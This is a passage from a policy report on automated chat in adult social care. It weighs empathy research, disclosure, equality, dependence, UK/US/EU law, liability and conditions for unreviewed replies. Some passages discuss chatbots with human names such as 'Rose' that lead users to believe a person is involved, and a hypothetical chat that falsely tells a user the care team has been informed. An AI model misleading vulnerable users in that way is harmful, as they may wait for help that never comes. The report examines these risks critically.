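Some of these objections were developed at a meeting in Oxford in February 2024, where about thirty organisations and individuals discussed generative AI in adult social care. In a statement on the website of the Institute for Ethics in AI (2024), they said that human rights and trusting relationships should be at the centre of care, and that AI should mainly help people provide better care. The project grew to more than 70 organisations and individuals, including people who draw on care, and the government's guidance for social care now includes its work. In its white paper, from the University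 of Oxford, the project starts with what people value in care, such as dignity, equality, and choice and control, and then considers whether AI supports or undermines it. A council that starts instead with its unanswered calls will probably judge automated chat by how many enquiries it answers, and may never ask what the callers wanted from a person.

### Attention from another person

Social care includes emotional support, and part of the value of that support is that somebody chose to give it. If so, a chatbot that writes the same words as a kind adviser still provides less. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* explains that the giver might matter because a friend who listens gives up time and energy, while a chatbot gives up neither.

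The best reply is that the listener's sacrifice matters less than how the other person feels afterwards. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, accepts that the technology has serious pitfalls but argues that its expressions of empathy could improve people's welfare.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received replies written by AI. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when the label said that a person had written them. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference for replies that only showed understanding, but it mattered for replies that claimed to share the person's feelings or to care. Some participants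 chose to wait for a human to read what they had written, even though the human would not reply.

Newer experiments give less consistent results. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, showed people relationship advice written by humans and by GPT-4, with labels that were sometimes false. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect. In the second, with 500, every page repeated the label, and participants rated the quality of the advice 0.31 points lower on a five-point scale if they thought AI had written it. They also rated GPT-4's advice 0.59 points higher than the human advice, whatever the label. Ebrahimi, Weisker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Assigned Label*, found no significant label effect among 187 users of a mental-health chatbot, but they didn't check whether the users believed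 the label.

People favor human responders more consistently in their choices than in their ratings. In three studies reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined themselves in various situations and chose whether a human or an AI would respond. They chose a human 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI replies they received higher. Between 11% and 25% of participants chose AI in most situations. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026), a review of the wider research, similarly concludes that people rate AI's words highly, rate them lower when they know an AI wrote them, and still tend to prefer a human.

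The lower ratings for AI-labelled messages seem real but modest, and they may depend on how prominent the label is. Few of these participants urgently needed comfort, and Festor and colleagues suspect that people in medical or palliative care would be more reluctant to accept it from a machine. The objection has little force when someone asks about a stairlift, but much more when a widower writes that the evenings are unbearable, because even a good reply may not give him what he hoped for, which was to hear from a person.

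Reviewing each response would do little to meet this objection, because a reviewer who takes a minute to check and approve a reply to the widower hasn't kept him company. Rubin and colleagues also found that participants who suspected AI had helped with a supposedly human reply rated it as less empathic.

### What staff notice without being asked

Without being asked for help, a care worker who brings lunch may see yesterday's lunch in the bin, and a call handler may hear that the caller is short of breath. An automated chat receives only what the user types, so it will miss needs that a person might have noticed, even if it reads every word correctly.

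Staff also need time to notice things. In The Care Workers' Charity's *Careworkers' guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use of AI*, frontline workers who met in May 2024 say they often go a full day without a break and struggle to get through their tasks. They believe AI could assist them but not replace them. ADASS's *Why social care professionals are leading the way in purposeful AI adoption* quotes a manager in Suffolk who didn't feel present in conversations because they were trying to write everything down. The article promotes AI note-taking, but the problem it describes is familiar. Note-taking software could help staff notice more during a conversation, but they would have no chance to notice anything if software replaced them in it.

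Monitoring can also reveal needs that staff would have missed, as it did when Annie's software found people without food. Lacey reports that sensors in people's homes can reveal new patterns and sometimes show that a person needs more support. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes chatbot use as a way to see which legal needs existing services don't meet. A council could also learn a lot about people's needs by reading the questions they ask a chatbot late at night.

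However, these needs become visible only if a sensor measures them or someone types them, so even a perfect classifier would miss what users don't write. To find out what it misses, the invented council could ring 100 randomly chosen users who had left a number and ask about food, heating and medicine. If four had a serious need they hadn't mentioned, the same rate across 52,000 conversations would mean about 2,080 unmentioned needs a year, in addition to the 520 disclosures. A sample of 100 is small, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 10%.

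No published study seems to compare how many unmet needs come up this way in chat and on the phone. Until one does, the argument is strongest where chat replaces a home visit and weaker where it replaces a short call to a busy contact centre. In Hackney, for example, a call handler who heard that an older person hadn't eaten for days told the volunteer to fill in a form.

### Knowing that it is a machine

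Respecting someone's choices means telling them whether they are talking to a person or a machine. Some people with dementia, a learning disability or a severe illness can't understand that a chatbot is a machine, or can't remember it for long, so even a clearly worded notice on the screen doesn't give them an informed choice.

Council staff and suppliers told Lacey that they didn't know what a person needs to understand to give meaningful consent to AI, or how to proceed when someone lacks the capacity to agree or object. They also wanted a simple way to explain AI that wasn't misleading. Chat makes this harder because a few typed sentences don't reliably show whether someone has understood the notice, while a call handler can at least slow down and ask.

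Even people with no known impairment can lose track of whether a human or an AI is advising them. In the second experiment by Festor and colleagues, every page told participants which of the two had written the advice and showed a matching icon, yet 103 of 616 people failed a check on what they had been told. The average age after exclusions was 37. Some of those who failed were probably rushing through a paid task, but people also rush through council websites.

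Remembering the notice may not make users more careful either. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI-written arguments about public policy persuaded people just as well when they knew an AI had written them. A notice is still worth having because people are entitled to know, but a council shouldn't rely on it to make them check an answer.

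Some services also weaken their own notices by giving the AI a human name, such as Bradford's Annie and West Northamptonshire's Rose, though a plainer name would be easy to use. IMPACT's *Exploring the use of AI in Adult Social Care* reports discussions in seven local networks across the UK, which included people who draw on care, carers and staff. Members worried that a human name could deceive people and lead them to treat the AI as a friend.

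One could argue that mistaking a chatbot for a human is harmless if the answer is right and the person feels better. Staff who care for someone with dementia don't correct every false belief. Research in Practice asks whether such "benevolent deception" is ethical, and cites a review in which 69.3% of participants were uncomfortable with letting a person with dementia believe a robot was human.

Mistaking a chatbot for a person can be dangerous. A woman who tells a chatbot called "Rose" that her tablets have run out may believe that somebody at the council now knows and will come. Even if the chatbot answers correctly and gives her the right phone number, she could wait for someone to come instead of calling.

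### Who gets the person

Human attention is expensive, and automated chat makes it easy to ration. People who are confident, fluent and persistent, or who have a relative to argue for them, will reach an adviser, while others will accept the chatbot. Research in Practice asks whether social care is creating a two-tier system, in which people with resources get human care and the rest get artificial care.

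Pressure to save money makes this more likely. Contributors told Lacey that it could push councils into using AI before they had thought through the ethics. The care workers want councils to balance spending on AI with better pay and training for staff. IMPACT's members noted that AI tools also need staff to write, monitor and update them, so the savings may be smaller than a council expects.

Supporters of chat can reply that the old system already had two tiers, because a phone line serves only people who can hear, speak English and ring during office hours. IMPACT's members described AI tools that help people with impaired sight, prompt people through daily tasks and explain complicated letters. One network discussed a video encouraging autistic people and people with learning disabilities to use AI, and a second video for supported people and frontline care staff that would also suit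 people who don't speak. A phone line doesn't give someone who doesn't speak a human alternative to chat, so they need a member of staff who can type.

There is little direct research on how many people who draw on care would prefer a machine, whether for privacy or because it is easier to communicate with. The nearest evidence comes from other groups, such as the young people who felt less anxious about a chatbot than a therapist. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, surveyed 1,127 carers in England about AI note-taking rather than chat, and found attitudes ranging from enthusiastic to resistant. In an industry survey reported by Horton (2026), in *People still want a human touch amid public sector's AI push*, 39% of UK adults wanted more human interaction from their local council, but many others didn't ask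 for it.

People who choose the chat don't always prefer it. Research in Practice notes that older people may accept artificial care to avoid being a burden, and they might well say in a survey that they were satisfied.

The equality objection is much weaker if everyone can reach a person with similar effort, but an overall success rate may not show whether they can. Suppose 100 users ask for a person, 90 in English and ten in Punjabi. If 72 of the English speakers and three of the Punjabi speakers reach one the same day, the council can report a success rate of 75%, even though the rate is 80% for English speakers and 30% for Punjabi speakers.

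### A warm voice at any hour

A lonely man might get kind replies from the chat at any hour, however often he writes. He might start writing every night and ring his sister less often. Such easy comfort could weaken his reasons to seek out people, who demand more of him but can also visit him.

Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, calls this kind of reliance "emotional offloading", according to the Association for Psychological Science. Loneliness can push people to look for company, and a chatbot that relieves it may remove that push. Researchers have raised this concern, but the association's article doesn't cite a trial showing that it happens. The Oxford Internet Institute also considers it an open question when AI support adds to human relationships and when it replaces them.

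The man may also have no sister to ring. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites research in which talking about feelings for 25 minutes helped people whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. Ong himself sees a role for tools that support relationships, such as ElliQ, a companion robot that prompts older people to contact their families. A council's chat has no commercial reason to keep the man talking, unlike the companion apps that Research in Practice describes.

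The chat's design can therefore reduce the risk. The chat can acknowledge that six years of caring for a wife must be exhausting without claiming to care about the user. Rubin's results suggest it would lose little by leaving out such claims, since people who know they are reading an AI's words discount its claims of feeling the most. It can also suggest a lunch club or a befriending service, and offer a call from a person.

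The council still needs to notice when someone has come to rely on the service. If five people wrote every night, they would account for 35 of the 1,000 weekly conversations. A usage report would count those 35 as demand met, and if the service were anonymous, nobody could see that they came from the same five people.

### What a human alternative would repair

Some of these losses come from chat itself, and others arise only when people have nobody else to turn to. Having a person approve every reply addresses different losses than offering a person on request.

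| What is lost | If users can easily reach a person | If a person approves each reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Largely restored for those who ask | Hardly restored, because the user still reads an AI draft |
| Needs that staff would notice | Partly restored, through voice or a visit | Little restored, because the reviewer sees only text |
| Understanding that it is a machine | Still missing for some users | Still missing, though a reviewer may spot confusion |
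| Equal access to a person | Restored if the effort is similar for everyone | Still missing |
| Independence from the chat | Partly protected | Partly protected, if the reviewer recognises a regular user |

If these objections are right, a council would usually do more good by paying staff to talk to people than to approve drafts. But an open phone line won't help the woman waiting for Rose, because she thinks she has already spoken to somebody. A relative or care worker who knows her may have to judge whether she should use the chat at all.

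## What do laws and regulators require, and who answers for a missed crisis?

Almost no rule requires a person to approve each reply before a care service's chat sends it. Some rules require looser human oversight, such as regular monitoring or the right to have a person reconsider a decision. Many require only a result, such as accurate advice or safe care, and let the organisation decide how to achieve it. A few American states go further and ban AI from conducting therapy.

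In *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace (2026) point out to Scottish health and council leaders that the UK has no AI-specific law. Councils therefore have to apply older laws on care, data and negligence to AI. Care providers seem to find this hard. In *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds*, Lepone (2026) reports a charity's call for more support to help them introduce AI safely.

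### Official guidance in England

The newest English guidance is *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), which the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care published jointly on 20 November. It is mainly for councils and is non-statutory. Councils have a legal duty to act under the statutory guidance on the Care Act but not under this document, so it can't by itself make review of each response compulsory. If a resident came to harm, however, a council that had ignored it would have to explain why, because a court or ombudsman could use it as evidence of good practice.

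The government has promoted the guidance mostly as a way to save staff time. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) says the guidance covers governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. The examples are mainly tools for staff, such as Hey Geraldine, an assistant in Peterborough that has answered over 1,200 questions using an experienced occupational therapist's knowledge. Professional oversight is a normal part of using such tools, since a professional asks the question and decides what to do with the answer. No professional takes part in a fully automated chat.

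Care providers have separate guidance, published in September, which updates material from an older website, according to Dementia Community's *Updated guidance and resources published*. It requires staff to review AI-written care plans, which is close to reviewing each response, but for care plans rather than chat. The guidance also refers readers to the Oxford project, which focuses on the values of care, as set out in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI in Social Care White Paper* (2025). That focus amounts to a test of results, which a chat could pass or fail whether or not someone reviews its responses.

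The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, says in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* that AI can enhance human decision-making but not replace it. For human oversight, it asks providers to monitor and evaluate AI outputs continuously, which they can do after a reply has gone out. It also expects them to offer non-digital routes to care for people who need them, and to have ways to report and investigate failures.

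These principles have legal weight because CQC links them to regulations it enforces, including those on safe care and good governance. CQC doesn't approve particular products, so a supplier can't sell a "CQC-approved" chatbot. Using AI doesn't by itself raise or lower a provider's rating.

Whether automated chat needs human oversight depends largely on what counts as a decision. Islington Council's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care* tells its staff that decisions should always involve human oversight, and lists chatbots for quick guidance or signposting among current uses. On that reading, a chatbot may explain how to request a care assessment but may not decide who gets one.

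### What the Care Act requires

Section 4 of the Care Act 2014 requires every English council to provide an information and advice service about care. The service must cover how the local system works, what care is available, how to get it and how to raise concerns about an adult's safety. The information must be accessible to the people who need it and proportionate to their needs. Automated chat can provide part of this service, because the Act doesn't require a person to write each answer. A council that offered only automated chat would probably breach the duty, since many people who need care can't use it.

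The section 42 duty to make safeguarding enquiries is harder to apply to automated chat, because it depends on what the council has reasonable cause to suspect. Suppose the 80-year-old whose nephew has moved in loses her savings, and the council finds her conversation in a log that nobody had opened. The council could argue that no member of staff suspected anything. Her family could answer that the council received all her messages and can't avoid its duty by leaving them unread. No court seems to have decided this, but the family's argument looks stronger, particularly if the risk classifier had flagged the conversation.

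A council can't pass this duty to its supplier either. Section 79 of the Act lets councils delegate many of their care functions to other organisations, but not safeguarding. When a council delegates a function, the law generally treats the contractor's acts as the council's own.

### Health details and automated decisions

A conversation about care usually includes health information, which UK data-protection law treats as especially sensitive. The council needs a lawful basis for using any personal data and must meet a further condition for health data. It must also assess the risks to users before launch if those risks are likely to be high, as they are with a new technology used by vulnerable people.

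Some services seem to have skipped this work. Mondaq's *Public Sector Due Diligence On AI Systems Needs To Improve* describes a chatbot company, apparently used by central government and numerous councils, that asked carers for their sick relative's name and medical conditions. Its privacy notice gave no proper legal basis for collecting this information. Reviewing each response wouldn't have fixed that, because the company had the relative's details before anyone could read the reply.

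Data-protection law comes closest to requiring a human check when software makes a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Under changes made by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. The person affected must then be able to learn about the decision, challenge it and have a human reconsider it. If the decision relies on health data, the organisation also needs either the person's explicit consent or both a legal or contractual ground and a substantial public interest.

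A refusal to assess someone for care is almost certainly a decision of this kind, while an answer about a lunch club's opening hours is not. Sorting requests by urgency is less clear-cut, but if software puts a man's request in the ordinary queue and he waits six weeks for help with washing, the effect on him is probably significant. The council would then need either to involve a person meaningfully in the decision or to have a legal ground for not doing so.

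A reviewer in name only may not be enough. According to Mayer Brown's *The Pensions Regulator Sets Out Seven Principles For Trustees' Use Of AI* (2026), the data-protection regulator's draft guidance says human approval must be active and meaningful. Someone who approves 60 decisions an hour might not meet that standard, especially as people often accept a machine's mistakes. If the chat can also act for the user, for example by cancelling a visit, the council should watch for the regulator's guidance on AI agents, which Malcolm expects in spring 2027.

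### Scotland's interim position

Scotland is still writing its full policy on AI in health and social care. In the meantime, McLaughlin and colleagues say that AI should support professional judgement, not replace it, with appropriate human oversight of decisions that affect people and services. They ask each organisation to make a group responsible for AI risks, keep reassessing those risks after launch, and scrutinise higher-risk uses more closely. The word "appropriate" allows a council to argue that monitoring is enough for a chat that gives information.

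Scottish safeguarding law may be more lenient than English law when nobody has read a chat log. Under the Adult Support and Protection (Scotland) Act 2007, a council must make inquiries if it "knows or believes" that someone is an adult at risk and that it might need to intervene. It is harder to show that a council believed something none of its staff had read than to show that it had reasonable cause for suspicion, which is the English test.

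### American laws on AI therapy

Three American states passed laws on AI in mental-health care in 2025, and they treat automated chat very differently.

Illinois has the strictest law. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and they may not let AI communicate directly with clients in a therapeutic way. Therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress under the Act. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it, which makes this one of the few laws to require human review of a specific AI output. A therapist who approved every chat reply might argue that the AI wasn't communicating directly, but the Act's wording doesn't make clear whether that would be allowed. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

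The Act also forbids licensed professionals from letting AI detect emotions or mental states. Read literally, that could stop a clinic from using a classifier to screen for suicidal thoughts, even though the law is intended to protect patients. The Act exempts peer support and public self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

Nevada's Assembly Bill 406 focuses more on companies. They may not offer an AI system programmed to do what would count as professional mental-health care if a person did it, or claim that their system can provide such care. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work but must check what it produces. Fines can reach $15,000.

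Utah's House Bill 452 allows mental-health chatbots to reply without human review of each response. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI, and the law restricts the supplier's advertising and sale of users' data. A supplier accused of practising therapy without a licence has a defence if it has filed a written safety policy with the state and follows it. Under that policy, licensed therapists must help develop and review the chatbot, the supplier must test it regularly, and there must be a way to respond in real time when someone is in acute danger. The tests should show that the chatbot's replies pose no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. Utah has therefore defined safety as "no worse than a human", which would be very hard to prove with the evidence so far. The state is also running a staged trial of automated prescription renewals.

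California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referring users to crisis services, and people harmed by a violation can sue. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary information chat.

Under federal law, the rules also depend on what a product is for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat an illness as a medical device, but it generally does not regulate low-risk wellness products. When its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for that purpose. An app that claims to treat depression normally needs FDA review before it reaches the public, but one that encourages people to sleep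 well does not. Companies therefore have an incentive to describe their products as wellness products, even if depressed people use them the same way they would use a treatment app.

### The European Union's high-risk categories

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Care chats can fall into this class in three main ways:

- a public body uses the system to decide whether someone is eligible for essential benefits or services
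- the system sorts emergency calls, or patients who need emergency health care
- the system is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that needs an outside body's approval

A chat that explains how home care works fits none of these categories. If it decided that someone didn't qualify for home care, it would probably be high-risk. The emergency category is less clear for a council, because a message about an empty fridge is urgent but isn't an emergency call in the usual sense.

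The EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each output, even for high-risk systems. It requires human overseers who understand the system's limits, are aware of automation bias, and can override its output or stop it. It requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Lawmakers evidently considered case-by-case checking and chose not to require it for care.

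An amending regulation, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as eligibility decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious, applies to ordinary chats as well as high-risk ones.

### Why Air Canada had to pay

The best-known decision on who answers for a chatbot's mistakes is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement discounts. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but Air Canada didn't give the discount after travel. The reply linked to a page with the correct rule.

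Moffatt took Air Canada to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had been careless, that he had reasonably relied on the statement, and that he had lost money as a result. The tribunal agreed on all five points and awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The link didn't help Air Canada, because the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to check one part of a website against another. This reasoning is a problem for any public service that relies on users to follow its links.

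Decisions of this tribunal don't bind other courts, and English courts could treat a free public service differently from a commercial airline. But English law has a closer case, *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018). A hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within about half an hour. He left after 19 minutes and later suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held that the hospital's duty of care included not giving patients misleading information of this kind, even through staff with no medical training. A council whose chat wrongly told someone that help was on its way could face a similar argument.

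A missed disclosure is legally different, because the chat hasn't given any false information. English courts are reluctant to hold public bodies liable for failing to protect someone from harm those bodies didn't cause. In *N v Poole Borough Council* (2019), the Supreme Court decided that a council hadn't taken on a duty to protect two children from abusive neighbours merely by investigating and monitoring their situation. A claimant usually has to show that the council took responsibility for protecting them, perhaps by telling them it would act.

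The law of negligence may therefore give a council more reason to prevent false statements than to catch disclosures. If the invented council's chat tells a woman "I've let the care team know", she has a reasonable claim if she waits and comes to harm. If it answers her question about stairlifts but ignores her mention of an empty fridge, her claim is weaker, although the danger may be greater. The Human Rights Act reduces this difference a little, because a public body can be liable if it knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to someone's life and did not take reasonable steps. A flagged message that nobody opened would be strong evidence of what the council ought to have known.

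### What a disclaimer can do

A disclaimer can help a user by explaining that the chat is software, what it covers and where to go in an emergency. It may also help the council in court, since relying on an answer about medicines is less reasonable if the screen clearly says that the chat can't advise on them.

Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business can't use a disclaimer to exclude liability to a consumer for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. This also applies to councils, because the Act counts local authorities' activities as business. A disclaimer for other losses, such as lost money, has to be fair. No disclaimer can cancel a council's duties under the Care Act.

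Where a company puts its disclaimer also matters. The company that Mondaq describes said in its privacy notice that it took no responsibility for its advice. A carer looking for help at night is unlikely to read a privacy notice, which is meant to explain how the company uses her data.

Public bodies also have reasons beyond liability to do more than warn people. In *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, Tennison (2026) allows that a disclaimer might be enough in the private sector, but argues that wrong advice in the public sector can harm the people who follow it and further reduce trust in public services. She chairs the panel, which advises the Government Digital Service, so her view may carry some weight with the teams building these tools.

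### Following a missed disclosure

Suppose the daughter who wrote on Friday night about her father's missing tablets gets no help, and he goes into hospital on Sunday. At least four parties could have contributed.

| Party | What may have gone wrong | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the classifier on suicide but not on neglect | Training data and test results |
| Operator | Raised the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms | Log of settings |
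| Council | Paid for no one to read alerts at weekends | Contract and staff rota |
| Duty worker | Opened the alert but didn't ring | Alert log and phone records |

In England, the father would probably claim against the council, since he has no contract with the companies. The council could try to recover the money from its supplier, but only as far as their contract allowed. The duty worker would rarely have to pay, because employers normally answer for their employees' negligence at work. A registered social worker might still face their professional regulator. It would be unfair to blame the worker alone if the operator had sent so many false alarms that people stopped taking them seriously.

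The father could also complain to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, who doesn't need to find negligence and treats a contractor's failings as the council's. If he had died and the local safeguarding board suspected neglect, it might have to review how the agencies had worked together. These routes may suit a missed disclosure better than a court case, because the ombudsman and the board can examine what happened at each stage and recommend changes.

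South Korea is trying to settle the same questions while it builds a national service. Its welfare ministry has chosen contractors to develop AI that monitors older and disabled people day and night. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s AI care rollout leaves accountability for missed crises unresolved* reports that blame for a missed warning sign could fall on the developer, the operator, the care workers who failed to respond, the institutions that train and manage those workers, or the local governments that oversee the project. The ministry's published request for proposals doesn't specify how they would share legal liability.

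Seo Min-su, who leads the ministry's AI policy for welfare and care, says this is a matter for legislation and ethics guidelines can't settle it, because each failure has a different cause. He expects court decisions to refine the system over time. That is a reasonable description of how law develops, but it means the first families harmed will have to bring the test cases.

Song Moon-sun, a welfare researcher at Kangnam University, doubts that they could win. She told the newspaper that older and disabled people would find it almost impossible to prove a defect in a complex algorithm, and that manufacturers might withhold records as trade secrets. Local governments could claim that they only distributed the devices. Song suggests liability insurance for AI care, which could compensate people more quickly, though an insurer would still want to know who was at fault before setting premiums.

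The ministry plans to introduce ethics guidelines and change related laws in 2027, and to set up a centre in 2028 to monitor errors and performance. Development has already begun, so people could be using the service before the rules are in place.

The EU has gone further in helping injured people prove their case. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove. UK product liability law dates from 1987, and it is unclear whether it covers software supplied on its own.

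A council can assign responsibilities by contract without waiting for legislation. Korea JoongAng Daily cites British guidance on digital telecare, published in October, which recommends setting out each party's role in handling failures from the bidding stage. For a chat service, the contract should name who reads alerts at each hour, who may change the alarm threshold, and who keeps the logs, and it should guarantee the council access to those logs after something goes wrong. The father's family still needs one organisation to answer to them, and under English law that will usually be the council.

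### Where chat without review is allowed

Whether a service needs review of each response depends more on the task than on the country.

| Jurisdiction | Information about services | Deciding who gets help, or how soon | Emotional support or therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Scotland | Allowed | Significant decisions need meaningful human involvement or a legal ground and safeguards | No general duty to review each response; medical-device rules apply to products meant to treat illness |
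| Illinois | Allowed | Outside the therapy law unless the decision is therapeutic | AI may not conduct therapy; treatment plans need a professional's approval |
| Nevada | Allowed | Outside the mental-health law unless it amounts to professional care | Companies may not offer AI as professional care |
| Utah | Allowed | Outside the chatbot law unless the service offers therapy | Allowed, with disclosure and limits on data and advertising |
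| European Union | Allowed, with notice that it is AI | Often high-risk, with human oversight but no approval of each output | Allowed, but medical devices face further rules |

The invented council could therefore lawfully run its chat as an information service if it met its duties on data, safeguarding and access. But residents won't use the chat only for information. If it sends only stairlift advice to the woman whose mother has an empty fridge, and nobody else sees her message, the effect is the same as a decision that her mother's case isn't urgent.

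## When is automation without review of each response defensible?

A care service can defend sending unreviewed replies if it sets out in advance what the chat must achieve, tests whether the chat achieves it, and goes back to human review when the chat fails. The evidence on errors, reviewers, guardrails and monitoring suggests eight conditions. Only some tasks can meet nearly all of them today.

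Utah has done more than most governments to write such conditions down. In January 2026 the American company Doctronic began using AI there to handle prescription renewals for long-term illnesses. The patient chats with the software, which recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Under the plan, doctors check fewer decisions as the evidence builds up. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy supervises the trial, and several of the trial's rules would suit a council's chat.

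### Conditions on the task

The task should be narrow enough for staff to list the questions the chat may answer and the source of each answer. Without this list, staff have nothing to check replies against. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the software to renew only listed drugs, about 190 in all, and bars it from starting a new one or changing a treatment plan. A council can test its chat's limits by having outsiders send 300 questions that aren't on the list and counting how many it tries to answer. Users don't keep to a list, however. The Local Government Association reports that people using Annie ask unstructured questions and sometimes just say how they feel. Because a narrow task doesn't limit what people tell the chat, the service still needs a risk classifier.

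Someone should also be able to notice and correct a mistake before it does lasting harm. Under a similar rule in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office is less willing to allow a test when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. A council can list the likely errors in each task and record who would notice each one, how soon, and what they could still do. A visitor who is given the wrong opening time notices the same day and comes back the next. If the chat puts an urgent request in the ordinary queue, nobody may notice for six weeks, and by then the council can only apologise. The answers also vary between users. Someone who needs two helpers and a booked taxi to leave the house may not try again for a month after being given a wrong opening time, so the council should fill in the list with its frailest users in mind.

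### Conditions on the evidence

The council should publish the share of disclosures that its chat misses, with an upper bound. It should set a limit for that bound before it sees any results. Suppose the invented council sets the limit at 5%, or 26 people a year. If its testers send 300 hidden disclosures and the chat misses no more than eight, the true miss rate is probably below the limit. Critics could fairly say that this treats 26 people as acceptable losses, but a council that states no limit also accepts some losses, without knowing how many.

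It should then compare the chat with the human service people now get. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) takes this approach to whether Doctronic's software should have access to patients' full medical records, weighing the advantages of access against the information American clinicians routinely use to renew prescriptions. A council's testers could present the same 300 problems to the chat and to the phone line, at the hours when people usually call, and count unanswered calls as failures. If the chat recognised 270 problems and the phone line 240, the difference would be ten percentage points, with a margin of error of about six points. At ten minutes each, the calls would take about 50 hours of advisers' time, so the testers should spread them over several weeks.

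A bad phone line is easy to outperform, and the council may have made it bad by cutting staff. The chat should therefore also have to meet the fixed limit on missed disclosures, which stays the same however bad the phone line gets.

### Conditions on the staff behind the chat

A handover only works if someone is there to receive it, which a council can check by sending a test disclosure at two on a Sunday morning. Small councils that can't fund a night team for the one or two real alerts they would get each week could share a team with their neighbours, or limit the chat to fixed wording at night. The supplier's contract also matters, because paying for each conversation finished without staff would reward the supplier for escalating less. Utah's office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by doing this.

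Users also need a way to reach a person that doesn't depend on software recognising danger. Utah's patients can ask for a person at any point without giving a reason. A council can test its own route with people who are deaf, speak Punjabi or type slowly, and compare how long each group waits. If most users ask for a person, the chat isn't what they needed, and the council should find that out before it cuts the phone line, even though managers may worry that so many requests will wipe out the savings.

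Staff should keep reading a random sample of conversations for as long as the chat runs, because tests cover only the dangers somebody thought of. Doctronic's agreement sets the long-term sample at 5% to 10% of renewals a month. A log of what the readers found and what the council changed as a result would show that this condition is met. People who confide in software because no human is listening may object to a stranger reading their words. The council should tell people before they start that staff may read their conversations, and accept that some will then write less.

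Finally, a named person on every shift should have the power to switch the chat off, and an unannounced drill will show how long that takes. It would be better for this person to come from the safeguarding team than from the people who bought the software, who may hesitate to stop their own project. Scult and colleagues describe a more selective control at Grow Therapy, where a therapist can turn off the AI coach for one client or for all of their clients.

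### What has happened in Utah

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software checks a national database for a more recent prescription, then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can send it to a doctor. The agreement, which both sides signed in October 2025, set out three phases.

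| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

250 patients is very few for a list of about 190 drugs, not much more than one per drug. The office has since changed the rule, and each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to the second phase. The office must also approve the move. Even if a group had no errors in 250 prescriptions, the upper bound on its error rate would still be 1.2%.

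The agreement names the measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but not the scores needed to pass. The office says that missing a benchmark stops the move to the next phase. That is the right rule, but outsiders can't check whether it is followed without knowing those scores. It is also unclear how many cases will be checked in the second phase. The agreement requires a doctor to check all of them, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10%.

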